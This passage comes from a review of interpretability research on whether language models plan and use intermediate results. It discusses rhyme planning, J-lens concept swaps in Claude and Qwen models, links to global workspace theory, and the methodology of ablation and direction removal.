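A rhyme plan specifies one word, or only its sound, at a place fixed by the form of the poem. A plan with many steps would need to represent several subgoals and their order, and later steps would depend on the results of earlier ones. None of the couplet experiments tests for this kind of plan. Hanna and Ameisen note that most research on latent planning looks for evidence of a goal, not for reasoning about how to reach it. Even their stricter definition requires only that the goal influence the words leading up to it. A model could meet that definition by learning which words tend to come before "light", without comparing alternative routes or working out a sequence of actions.

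Rhyming seems to depend on content that fluent wording doesn't need. Hanna and Ameisen took couplets that the models had completed with a correct rhyme and, at the end of the first line, suppressed the features that mark the end of a line of poetry. Rhyming accuracy fell below 20% in all but the smallest model, while the new lines still read fluently. Hanna and Ameisen judged the fluency by inspection rather than measuring it. The suppressed features were specific to verse, so the result is little evidence of whether other kinds of planning depend on similar content.

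The mechanisms a model uses to plan rhymes may not be the ones it uses for other tasks. The two attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions, and Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets in Qwen-3. They expect models to learn planning case by case, starting with the cases that reduce training loss most. If they are right, a model's ability to plan a rhyme is poor evidence that it can plan a proof.

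## Changing an intermediate step and reusing a concept

A planned rhyme eventually appears in the text, so an intervention can produce it just by making that word more likely. In a two-step question, however, the model never writes the intermediate result. If researchers replace that result inside the model and the model gives the answer that follows from the replacement, the obvious explanation is that a later step used the intermediate result as input, though most of the work is in ruling out simpler explanations.

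### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the same study that found "rabbit" at the line break. Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers used their transcoder's features to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features activate which others on a single prompt. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to activate features that promote "Austin". Haiku also used a shortcut alongside these two steps.

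The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of Haiku, so the researchers checked it by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Haiku gave an answer that was not a capital. Haiku therefore seems to work out which state the question is about separately from working out that the answer should be a capital.

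To make the swap, the researchers took the California features from a prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swapping in features for places that are not US states could also produce the matching answer, but some of these features had to be injected more strongly. The researchers suggest that those features fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt had engaged.

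This shows that Haiku can use an intermediate step it doesn't write out, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. The way they applied the interventions also guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the feature measurements, so they treat changes in Haiku's answers as the most important evidence.

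### From single examples to fifty questions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeats this kind of test with J-lens swaps, which need no transcoder. In the simplest case, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the number of legs in the answer from 8 to 6. Another prompt asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Replacing these with "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"), so the model had used the English concept to produce a Chinese word.

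The intermediate step can also be a decision. In one experiment, the prompt gave the model a history of choices between A and B, the last of which was A. It then said the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad, and told the model to consider whether to repeat or switch before answering with a single letter. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, although both versions mentioned both strategies. Swapping these representations reversed the model's choice in both versions.

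To measure how often swaps work, the Anthropic researchers wrote 50 two-step questions with known intermediates. For each one, they replaced the intermediate with another random concept from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer implied by the new concept became the model's top choice. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps that used logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

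Every intermediate in the set has a single-token name, so missing vocabulary did not cause the failures, though it can for names that span several tokens. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian", and swapping the vectors for the name fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not change the answer. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with the template lens, which has a vector for each whole name, changed it to "German".

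### Whether the intermediate already contains the answer

Swapping the intermediate could change the answer even if the model doesn't compute the answer from it. If the vector for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", and "ant" with "6", then swapping the animal vectors also partly swaps the number vectors. To test this, the researchers swapped either the intermediates or the answers at different depths in Sonnet 4.5. If the intermediate swap worked only by also swapping part of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Sonnet therefore seems to use the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

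Anthropic also asked the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda to review the work. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026) raises a subtler possibility, using the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might work out in parallel that champagne is generally related to France and that the answer should be a capital. Adding "Frenchness" to "is a capital" would then give Paris, without the model needing to identify a country and look up its capital.

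A small calculation shows why a successful swap can't rule this out. Let f stand for Frenchness and g for Chineseness, let n mark something as a country and c mark it as a capital, and suppose that all four are perpendicular directions of length 1. France is then f + n, China is g + n and Paris is f + c. Suppose the activation already contains Paris, so h = f + c. Because France and Paris share f, the swap procedure finds 2/3 of a unit of France in this activation, along with −1/3 of a unit of China. Exchanging the two amounts takes away one unit of France and adds one of China:

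h′ = (f + c) − (f + n) + (g + n) = g + c

The result is Beijing, so the model would seem to have looked up the capital of China, even though the swap had only edited an answer that was already there. Swapping Paris for Beijing directly would have the same effect.

If Frenchness explained the results, swapping the intermediate and swapping the answer should work about equally well at any depth. In Sonnet's workspace layers, swapping the intermediate worked significantly better, so Nanda considers the parallel explanation unlikely for that model. The explanation is also more plausible for some questions than for others. A capital city and its country plausibly share a component, but it is much harder to see what "8" would share with "spider", since spiders are not the only animals with eight legs. However, the 17% figure is a median, so the model could still answer some of the 50 questions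 in the parallel way.

### The J-space part of an intermediate and the rest

The swaps show that J-lens vectors can redirect a second step, but another representation of the same concept might work just as well, so they don't show that these vectors have a special role. The Anthropic researchers therefore built representations of intermediates without the J-lens. To represent China, for example, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates.

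They split each of these vectors into its J-space part, which typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. They then swapped only one part at a time on 90 two-step questions.

| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the concepts' names | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged vector | 61% |
| Remainder of the averaged vector | 28% |
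| Remainder, with the concept's J-space content held at its original values | 6% |

The small J-space part worked as well as the J-lens vectors and more than twice as well as the much larger remainder. The last row helps explain how the remainder had any effect. Later layers can compute the new concept from the changed remainder and write that concept into the J-space. Holding the J-space content fixed prevents this and removes most of the effect.

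This is the best evidence so far that two-step reasoning depends on an identifiable kind of content. The J-lens selects directions that make the model more likely to say "China", but those directions might not have led it to give China's capital. The result is also striking because when the researchers swapped only the J-space part, the answer usually matched the new concept, even though the remainder still represented the original one.

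The 6% figure comes from holding the J-space at its original values, which keeps the old concept in as well as keeping the new one out. The result therefore shows that the second step follows the J-space when the J-space and the remainder carry different concepts. It doesn't show that the remainder could not support the second step alone. Testing that would require removing the J-space content instead of preserving it.

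### Three results in one line of arithmetic

Arithmetic allows a stricter test because one prompt can require several intermediate results in a fixed order. Claude Opus 4.5 completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, without first writing 21 or 42.

At the last token of the prompt, the J-lens showed none of the three numbers in the first third of the network. They then rose in rank together until about 71% of the way through, where they separated and 21 reached first place. The number 42 followed about 8% of the depth later, and 49 reached first place only in the final layers. Nanda finds this order compelling but notes that the researchers sampled only some of the layers, so the boundaries may be less sharp than they look. The sample had 25 layers, so 21 and 42 reached first place only about two sampled layers apart.

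The researchers confirmed the order without the J-lens. They calculated the difference between the average activations on prompts where the first result was 21 and on prompts where it was another number, then added that difference to the activation at a single layer. This changed the final answer to the one implied by the new number when done about 71% of the way through the layers, but had no effect much earlier or later. Replacing 42 in the same way worked at about 79%, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers, as expected if each result matters only until the next step has used it.

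A further set of swaps, on Sonnet 4.5, shows that the model operates on these numbers and doesn't merely pass them towards the output. The researchers put the same number, 63, in two different places:

| Swap | Calculation it implies | Answer that became the top choice |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

In the first two rows, the same vector led to 70 in one place and 133 in the other, so it could not have already contained the answer. Something like Frenchness could not explain these results either, because they depended on which operations remained.

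The researchers had not listed the intermediate in the last row in advance. They found it with an attribution graph whose nodes were J-lens vectors. The model had apparently combined the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single operation, doubling, and the 2 itself never appeared in the graph. Changing the doubling operation changed the answer.

Other parts of the sum were much less visible in the J-space. Swapping 4 or 17 for other numbers had essentially no effect, and 21 appeared in the graph already computed. The researchers conclude that the model performs the first addition outside the J-space. Swapping the final 7 made the implied answer much more likely but did not make it the top prediction. Most of the influence on the output also ran through the parts of the graph that J-lens vectors don't account for. Even in this favourable example, the J-space contains only some of the results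 and one of the operations.

### One concept under many questions

Nanda gives a reason to expect a model to use one shared representation of a concept for many purposes. When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", along with other facts such as "Chicago", before it has processed the words that determine which fact is needed. Many later circuits might use "basketball", and many other names might lead to it, so it is efficient for them all to share one direction, much as parts of a program share a standard interface. But if only one circuit produces a concept and only one uses it, the two could use a direction that no other circuit shares.

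To test for this, the Anthropic researchers asked the model for France's capital, language and continent, and made the same swap of "France" for "China" each time. The model gave China's capital, language and continent instead.

The full test used countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four items, which gives 12 ordered pairs to swap. Testing each pair on four kinds of question made 192 trials. The new item's answer became the model's top choice in 76 of them, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%.

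The success rate varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. The other 34 successes were month and animal swaps, and month swaps worked more often than animal swaps. In most failures, the model still gave the original item's correct answer, though the new item's answer had often moved up the ranking.

Swaps failed most often when the activation, before any intervention, was only weakly aligned with the J-lens vector for the original item. Alignment was strongest for countries and weakest for number words. Part of this relationship comes from the method, because weak alignment leaves the swap little to exchange. This would also explain why doubling the swap's strength produced a net gain of 25 successful trials.

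The researchers offer two explanations for the results with number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the J-lens vectors for number words don't match. In the second case, "three" could be a widely shared concept that the swap failed to change. In the arithmetic prompt, swaps also failed for numbers that appeared in the text, such as 4 and 17, but worked for 21 and 42, which the model had to compute. The number in the reuse test was also in the prompt, so models may have dedicated circuits for familiar operations on numbers they have just read. The Anthropic researchers examined one addition feature that is active when both numbers fall in certain ranges and promotes their approximate sum, much like an entry in a lookup table. Such a circuit could work largely without a shared representation, but no experiment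 has directly compared the two explanations.

The success with countries also has a weakness, because a shared component such as "Frenchness" is most plausible for countries. If the model's representations of France's capital and language both contain a French component, replacing that component would change both answers without any new lookup. The continent is a better test because Europe is no more associated with France than with Germany.

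*JLence*, a small independent reproduction on open models, found that the France swap redirected the capital, language, continent and currency together in two Qwen2.5 models and Gemma-2-9B. As a control, it applied the same swap to a question about Germany, where the answer should have remained Berlin. It did in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the probability of Beijing stayed around 0.5%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probability of Berlin fell from 48% to under 1%. In Gemma, Beijing replaced Berlin with a probability of 72%, higher than it reached on the question about France. In the latter two models, the swap seems to have replaced something common to European countries rather than the concept of France in particular. The 192 Anthropic trials do not settle whether Claude is different, because each one swapped out the item that the prompt was about.

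### The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia ran the main independent check of these results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They had an advance draft of the Anthropic paper and built a J-lens for Qwen from 25 passages of text. They had to write new test questions that Qwen could answer, and they had not refined them much.

| What they tested | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
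|---|---|
| Changing which item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Distinct bands of layers | Somewhat similar, but less clean and with more overlap |
| Holding a concept in mind when told to | Moderate success |
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated, for both readings and swaps |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, which they still count as a replication |
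| Two-step facts | Weak effect, and swapping the answer worked better |
| Rhymes | Not replicated |
| Arithmetic | Not replicated |

They count the word associations as a success because their test accepted only one answer per item, and related words ranked much higher than others when they inspected the results by hand.

Some single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary are whole Chinese phrases, such as 什么意思 ("what meaning"). The team also found that the J-lens often showed these phrases when a text was ambiguous, which the Anthropic paper does not report. They appeared in crossword clues, in puns, and at the line break after text that had looked like prose but was verse. Words such as "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. Pushing activations away from the phrases made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. For example, when told that a boiled egg is "hard to beat", the steered model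 praised eggs as a nutritious breakfast. Like "doubled", these phrases may represent an operation rather than a fact. The evidence is preliminary, because the team chose the prompts for their strong readings, and removing the phrases instead of pushing against them had little effect. Strong steering can also damage a model in ways that look like a specific failure.

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicate and that models do have some form of working memory for intermediate results, though he says he already suspected this and needed little persuading. The table gives weaker evidence of multi-step reasoning than his conclusion suggests. The results that held up best concern translation and spelling. The model failed both the rhyme and arithmetic tests, which most clearly require it to prepare or compute something in advance. Nanda thinks the cause could be a mistake by the team or Qwen's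 weaker abilities. The swaps may also have been the wrong strength, since Neuronpedia found that they were easy to make too strong in smaller models.

The result on two-step facts is the most informative. Swapping the intermediate seemed to work weakly at first, but swapping the answer directly worked consistently better. This is the reverse of what the Anthropic researchers found in Sonnet's workspace layers, and it removes the main reason for thinking that the intermediate swap acted on an earlier step. Nanda thinks the questions were too easy. The facts that Qwen could combine without writing anything down included many pairs like France and Paris, which may be related in the way the Frenchness explanation requires.

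If he is right, Qwen may not have been doing two-step reasoning on those questions, and they can't show how it would represent an intermediate step when it needs one. *JLence* is similarly ambiguous. On a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, its J-lens for Gemma-2-9B ranked "Paris" first and "France" just below it from layer 25. *JLence* interprets this as a two-step inference in progress, but the rankings would look much the same if the model had found both words by association.

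A better test would use questions whose intermediates and answers have no obvious component in common, such as animals and their numbers of legs, and would compare both swaps at every depth. Other researchers could now run it with fairly little work. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection that Blank has released, provides fitted J-lenses for eight open models, including Qwen 3.6 27B. For that model it also has a template lens with entries for phrases such as "New Zealand", so the questions could include intermediates whose names are longer than one token.

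## Controlled comparisons: one fact used for fluent text and for reasoning

The swaps described so far show that some reasoning takes its input from J-space content, but they don't show whether fluent text does too. Comparing a two-step question with ordinary prose would not answer this, because the two also differ in difficulty and in the facts they require. A cleaner test uses tasks that share the same passage and require the same fact, and varies only what the model has to do with that fact. If a swap then changes the result of one task but not another, the passage and the fact can't explain the difference.

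*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports two experiments of this kind, one on the language of a passage and the other on the width of its lines.

### A passage in Spanish

The Anthropic researchers chose eight short passages whose language was obvious but unlabeled. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. In every case, the researchers swapped the J-lens vector for the true language with the vector for another. The table shows the results for a Spanish passage when they swapped "Spanish" for "French".

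| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages, after the researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

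Across the eight passages, answers about the language followed the swap in essentially every trial, while the continuations and the detection of switches hardly changed. The language's name appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all the tasks. *J-Space* interprets these results to mean that the model has two routes for using the same fact, and that the swap disrupts only one of them.

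The result for the inserted sentence is the most surprising. If the model found the French sentence by comparing it with a J-space label for the rest of the passage, changing that label to "French" should have made the sentence seem to belong.

Naming the language is the least informative task, because the J-lens picks out directions that make the model more likely to say "Spanish" or "French". The author, greeting and currency tasks are better evidence, because the model had to use the language to find something else. But a shared French component could produce some of these answers without a lookup, as it could for France and its capital.

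The evidence from the unchanged continuation has a different weakness. The researchers applied the swap only at the question's tokens and left the activations at the passage unchanged. When the model continues the text, it can attend directly to the Spanish words in the passage, and each new Spanish word it writes makes further Spanish more likely. The continuation might therefore depend on J-space content at positions that the swap did not reach. Running the swap on the passage as well would test this.

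### Counting characters

The second experiment used the running character count that lets Claude end lines at the right width. The researchers gave the model eleven passages of several lines each. It had to continue the text, state the character count, or give the first letter of the count. This time the swap covered every token position and replaced each number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. These are the results for one passage:

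| Task | Numbers in the J-lens readout | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line breaks at about the right width | No change |
| State the count | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The other passages followed the same pattern, and the unmodified model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. An exact exchange would have turned 46 into 66, so the swap seems to have moved the count into the right range without setting its exact value. The readout was similarly imprecise in a separate test, showing 39, 41 and 43 alongside "forty" after a line of 40 characters.

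The first-letter question is probably the best test of reasoning in either experiment. Numbers appeared at more positions than when the model had to write the number, even though this question never required it to. To answer "S", the model also had to go from the number to its spelling, and a shared component like "Frenchness" is a much less natural explanation for that.

The main evidence that line-breaking does not use numbers in the J-space is that the readout showed none there. The swap also left the line breaks unchanged, but this is weaker evidence because there was almost nothing to exchange.

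The two experiments partly make up for each other's weaknesses. In the Spanish passage, "Spanish" was in the J-space and the model continued the text without using it, although the swap may have missed some of that content. In the line-width passages, the swap covered every position, but the count was absent from the J-space until a question required it, even though the model used it to place line breaks. A J-space readout taken during fluent writing can therefore include content the model isn't using to continue the text, and omit content it is using.

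*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* describes how the lens favors lasting features. This may explain part of that absence, since a running character count changes with every token. But the same lens showed numbers in the same passage once a question required them, so the question at least changed how the model represented the count.

Both experiments are small, and Nanda's team did not include either one in its replication on Qwen 3.6 27B.

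### What a question brings into the J-space

The researchers looked for the same effect with other properties of a text. In one passage, the grammar required an adjective next. When they asked for the next word, the model gave "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When they asked what part of speech would come next, words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. They saw a similar contrast for verb tense, British spelling, tone and other properties. In every case the model's next word fit the property, so the model had the information whether or not it was asked about it. These examples involve no swaps, so they show that asking about a property brings it into the J-space, but not whether the model uses it there.

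Another experiment suggests that a concept can register strongly in the J-space but weakly in the rest of the activation, or the reverse. The researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. They measured how strongly "python" registered in the J-lens, and also built a probe for real Python code and removed the probe's J-space part. The instruction raised "python" in the J-lens by several standard deviations but left the probe close to its baseline, whereas real Python code moved the probe strongly. In the reverse case, a past-tense sentence moved a probe for tense by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

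This pattern held on average across four categories with 24 examples each. It is good evidence that a label in the J-space can change without the model reclassifying the text. The instruction may still have changed something else outside the J-space, which the probes could miss because each measures only one direction.

### A structure learned from the prompt

Claude could bring the character count into the J-space when a question required it, but other models sometimes cannot make similar use of what they have just learned. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this with structures that exist only in the prompt. They arranged 16 or 25 unrelated words on a grid or a line without showing the model the arrangement. For a grid, the prompt contained a random walk, a long sequence in which each word is a neighbour of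 the one before, and for a line it contained pairs of neighbours.

As the prompt gets longer, the model's activations generally come to reflect the arrangement. One of the measures they used is normalised Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖² / Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average activation for word i, A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and both sums run over all pairs. Suppose three words form a line, and their activations lie at 0, 1 and 2 along some direction. The squared distances are 1 and 1 between neighbours and 4 between the two end words, so E is 2/6, or about 0.33. If all three activations were equally far apart, E would be about 0.67. A lower value means that neighbouring words have more similar activations.

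Lepori and colleagues then asked for the next word in two ways. In one, the sequence began the model's own reply, and the model had to continue it. In the other, the sequence was in the user's message, and the model had to answer a few formatting tokens later. Three sizes of Gemma 3 and the open model OLMo-2-13B reliably gave a valid next word when continuing the sequence directly, but struggled after the formatting tokens. Their activations reflected the arrangement about equally well in both cases, so a poorer representation does not explain the difference.

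In a harder task, the models received examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy reached about 40% on the smaller grid and was generally low elsewhere. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75% on the smaller grid. These models could therefore often learn the rule when they did not have to work out the arrangement themselves. Lepori and colleagues also found that activations for words in the examples reflected the grid less well than activations for the same words in the random walk.

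Written reasoning did not fully solve the problem. Models that could reason at length before answering, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both since superseded), did better on lines as a group, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The researchers tested two Gemini models further, and these got almost everything right when the prompt described the grid.

Lepori and colleagues describe the learned representations as largely inert, meaning that researchers can recover them but the model does not use them for the task. This fits the idea that information good enough for continuing a text needs further processing before other operations can use it. A simpler possibility is that the model continues the sequence by copying from earlier in it and ignoring the grid, since any word that has already followed the current word is a valid next word. Copying is harder once formatting tokens separate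 the last word from the answer. The study did not use the J-lens, which would have trouble here because a position on a grid has no one-word name.

### Whether "automatic" is a circular label

The Anthropic researchers suggest that "automatic" could mean independent of the J-space. If it does, no experiment could contradict the statement that automatic tasks do not need the J-space.

The measurements are not circular in this way, because the researchers computed the J-lens from unrelated text, without looking at which tasks would fail. The swap could have turned the Spanish continuation into French or left "Hola" unchanged. But calling line-breaking automatic then adds nothing to the observation that it works without numbers in the J-space.

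A related complaint concerns how the researchers chose the J-space. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* calls it an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". AXR Lab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* quotes Erik Hoel, who wrote that piece, as objecting that the study drops most requirements for a global workspace except those that naturally accompany the ability to report something. Hoel is disputing the link to consciousness, but his objection is also fair for the tasks here in which the model just names the swapped concept. It is much weaker against the change from "F" to "S", and it does not explain why the continuation stayed in Spanish.

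The researchers offer a more informative criterion, which is that the J-space is involved when the model has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the context specifies. This fits the task of giving the first letter of a character count, since a model is unlikely to have a dedicated circuit for that. The inserted French sentence is harder to classify. The context also requires the model to say whether a passage switches languages, so someone applying the criterion could reasonably have predicted that the answer would depend on the J-space. The wider suppression tests raise a similar puzzle, because suppression impaired performance on trivia questions but not on multiple-choice knowledge questions.

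The Anthropic researchers cannot yet predict which tasks will involve the J-space, and they acknowledge that they chose tasks where the distinction seemed clear. It would help if people sorted new tasks using the criterion before anyone ran a swap on them.

### Predictions from the human workspace

Research on people is another source of advance predictions. Global workspace theory, proposed by Bernard Baars, holds that the brain consists of many specialised processors working in parallel. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which makes it available to all the processors. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop a version of the theory based on neurons, respond to the Anthropic study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026). Anthropic published their response with two others in *External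 commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

Dehaene and Naccache think the language and line-width results closely match the theory, which predicts that routine processing continues without the workspace. They also suggest tests that researchers already use on people. One relies on the finding that people can produce a word that has come to mind without conscious access to it, but need that access to avoid the word deliberately.

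In Anthropic's version, one prompt mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country these implied or a different one. When the researchers removed the J-lens vector for "France" from the early workspace layers, the model could still name France. But across 63 such prompts, removing the vector for the implied concept made the model fail to avoid that concept about five times as often. Removing the vector for another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect.

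This supports the human prediction but complicates the division between automatic and flexible tasks. Naming the implied country is an explicit report, like naming a passage's language, yet the model could still do it after the intervention. Removing the vector from later workspace layers, however, made the model less likely to name the country. Whether a task depends on the J-space can therefore vary with the layer, and labeling the whole task automatic or flexible hides that variation.

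Another test varies the delay between a cue and what it predicts. People can learn without awareness that one stimulus predicts another if the two overlap, but not if a gap of a second or two separates them. The equivalent test for Claude uses sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river". Dehaene and Naccache report preliminary results in which suppressing the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent.

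Both cases are next-token prediction, so if this result holds up, some predictions would need the J-space and others would not, even when they rely on the same fact. The result would also resemble the trouble Lepori and colleagues' models had when a few tokens separated a sequence from its continuation.

Dehaene and Naccache propose testing this boundary more directly with sequences such as AAAAB. After the fourth A, a prediction based on recent items would be another A, while one based on the whole pattern would be B. In people, only the second kind of prediction requires consciousness.

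They caution that the parallel is only partial. In the brain, information enters the workspace through ignition, a sudden all-or-none increase in activity sustained by loops between regions. Claude's abrupt switch between two blended countries resembles ignition, but a transformer has no loops within a forward pass. Its successive layers and the tokens it writes may partly substitute for such loops.

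Capacity limits may also differ between people and the model. People can hold about three or four items in working memory, and doing two things at once usually causes clear interference. The Anthropic researchers asked the model to think about a concept such as citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. The answer appeared among the top five words of the readout in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the arithmetic was the only extra task. Dehaene and Naccache describe this drop as moderate. They also note that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, which matters more for questions about consciousness than for how the model processes text.

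Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI could be conscious, are less sure that the J-space is a workspace. In their commentary in the same collection, they find strong evidence for a privileged set of representations that models can report and reason with. They are not yet convinced that these form a unified stream, in which shared mechanisms control what enters and what effect it has. A full global workspace would also require separate modules that all receive the same information, and the Anthropic study does not show that Claude has them.

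The best structural evidence for a broadcast is that the next feed-forward part amplifies J-lens vectors more strongly than random directions, by a factor of about ten at the peak in the workspace layers. Butlin and colleagues point out that we should expect the J-lens to find influential vectors even if each one worked through a different mechanism. This is a serious objection to calling the J-space a workspace, but it is less of a problem for the comparison between fluent writing and reasoning, which requires only that the two depend on the same content to different degrees.

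## How a suppression experiment is built and what it can show

A swap changes one concept at a time, so even a large set of swaps covers only the concepts someone thought to test. A suppression experiment removes a whole set of representations and measures how much performance drops on each of many tasks. If reasoning depends on J-space content and fluent writing doesn't, suppressing the J-space should lower scores on two-step questions much more than it harms ordinary text. A drop in the reasoning score alone would be weak evidence of this, because almost any large enough removal hurts performance somewhat.

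Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, reports a removal that did harm but was not clearly selective. Huang looked for the five attention heads that mattered most when GPT-2 small repeated a sequence of words. On new prompts, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for a random head. But removing them also harmed an arithmetic task, by about 0.27. The difference between the harm to copying and the harm to arithmetic was not reliably larger than it was for random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger repeat).

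### What to remove

Experimenters can remove whole attention heads or feed-forward blocks, single neurons (the numbers computed inside a feed-forward block), or directions in the residual stream. This choice can determine whether a removal looks selective. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) identified the parts of five open models that mattered most for each of six tasks. Removing a task's own heads and blocks lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's, but the difference was 29.4 points for neurons. A second way of selecting the parts gave differences of 5.4 points for heads and blocks and 26.8 for neurons. Two tasks can therefore share nearly all their large components and still depend on different neurons inside them.

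To remove a direction, experimenters project it out of the activation:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

Here d is a vector of length 1, and the dot product h·d is the amount of h that lies along it. If d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then h·d = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new activation h′ has no component along d, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. If several directions overlap, projecting them out one at a time can restore part of an earlier one, so removing them completely requires projecting out their whole span.

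Removing a direction does not necessarily remove the information it carries. Jiang (2026) illustrates this in *Refit the Probe* with an activation that stores the same value y twice, h = (y, y). If a probe reads only the first copy, projecting out its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second copy. The network's performance collapses if it uses the first copy and does not change if it uses the second, so neither result shows whether the network needs y.

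Jiang found the same thing in small networks trained to track how deeply brackets were nested. Projecting out the probe's direction reduced their accuracy by close to a third, yet a new probe could read the depth as well as before. Jiang then kept finding and removing directions until no linear probe could beat chance. In two pretrained models, this reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

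A model can still write fluently after suppression by using the same information in another form. If it continues a Spanish passage after researchers remove "Spanish" from its J-space, it doesn't need that label there, but it still has information about the language.

### What to put in its place

A head or neuron always has some value, so removing it means choosing a replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared the usual replacements in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which one named person gives something to another. Each sentence stops just before the recipient's name, which the model has to supply. For each component, they also searched for the constant value that did the least harm. Any constant, including zero, deletes all the component's information about the sentence, so if zeroing does more harm than the best constant, the extra harm must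 have another cause.

| Method | Replacement value | Harm from the best constant, as a share of this method's harm (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 11.1% |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over many inputs | 33.0% |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another, randomly chosen input | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its value on a matched input without the relevant information | 88.9% |

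The other cause, which Li and Janson call spoofing, is that the replacement value gives later layers false information. For example, a value taken from a sentence about Germany could make the model treat a sentence about France as if it were about Germany. By their figures, spoofing accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the harm from zeroing a typical component. Counterfactual ablation avoids most spoofing, but it requires a suitable matched input for every prompt, which is hard to construct for ordinary prose.

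Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on one scale. They used pairs of true and false statements to study neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true. On their scale, a neuron's normal value is +1, its value on the opposite statement is −1, and the midpoint is 0. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 4, so setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives −2, which is further towards "false" than its value on the false statement. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives +2, which strengthens the signal that the change was supposed to remove.

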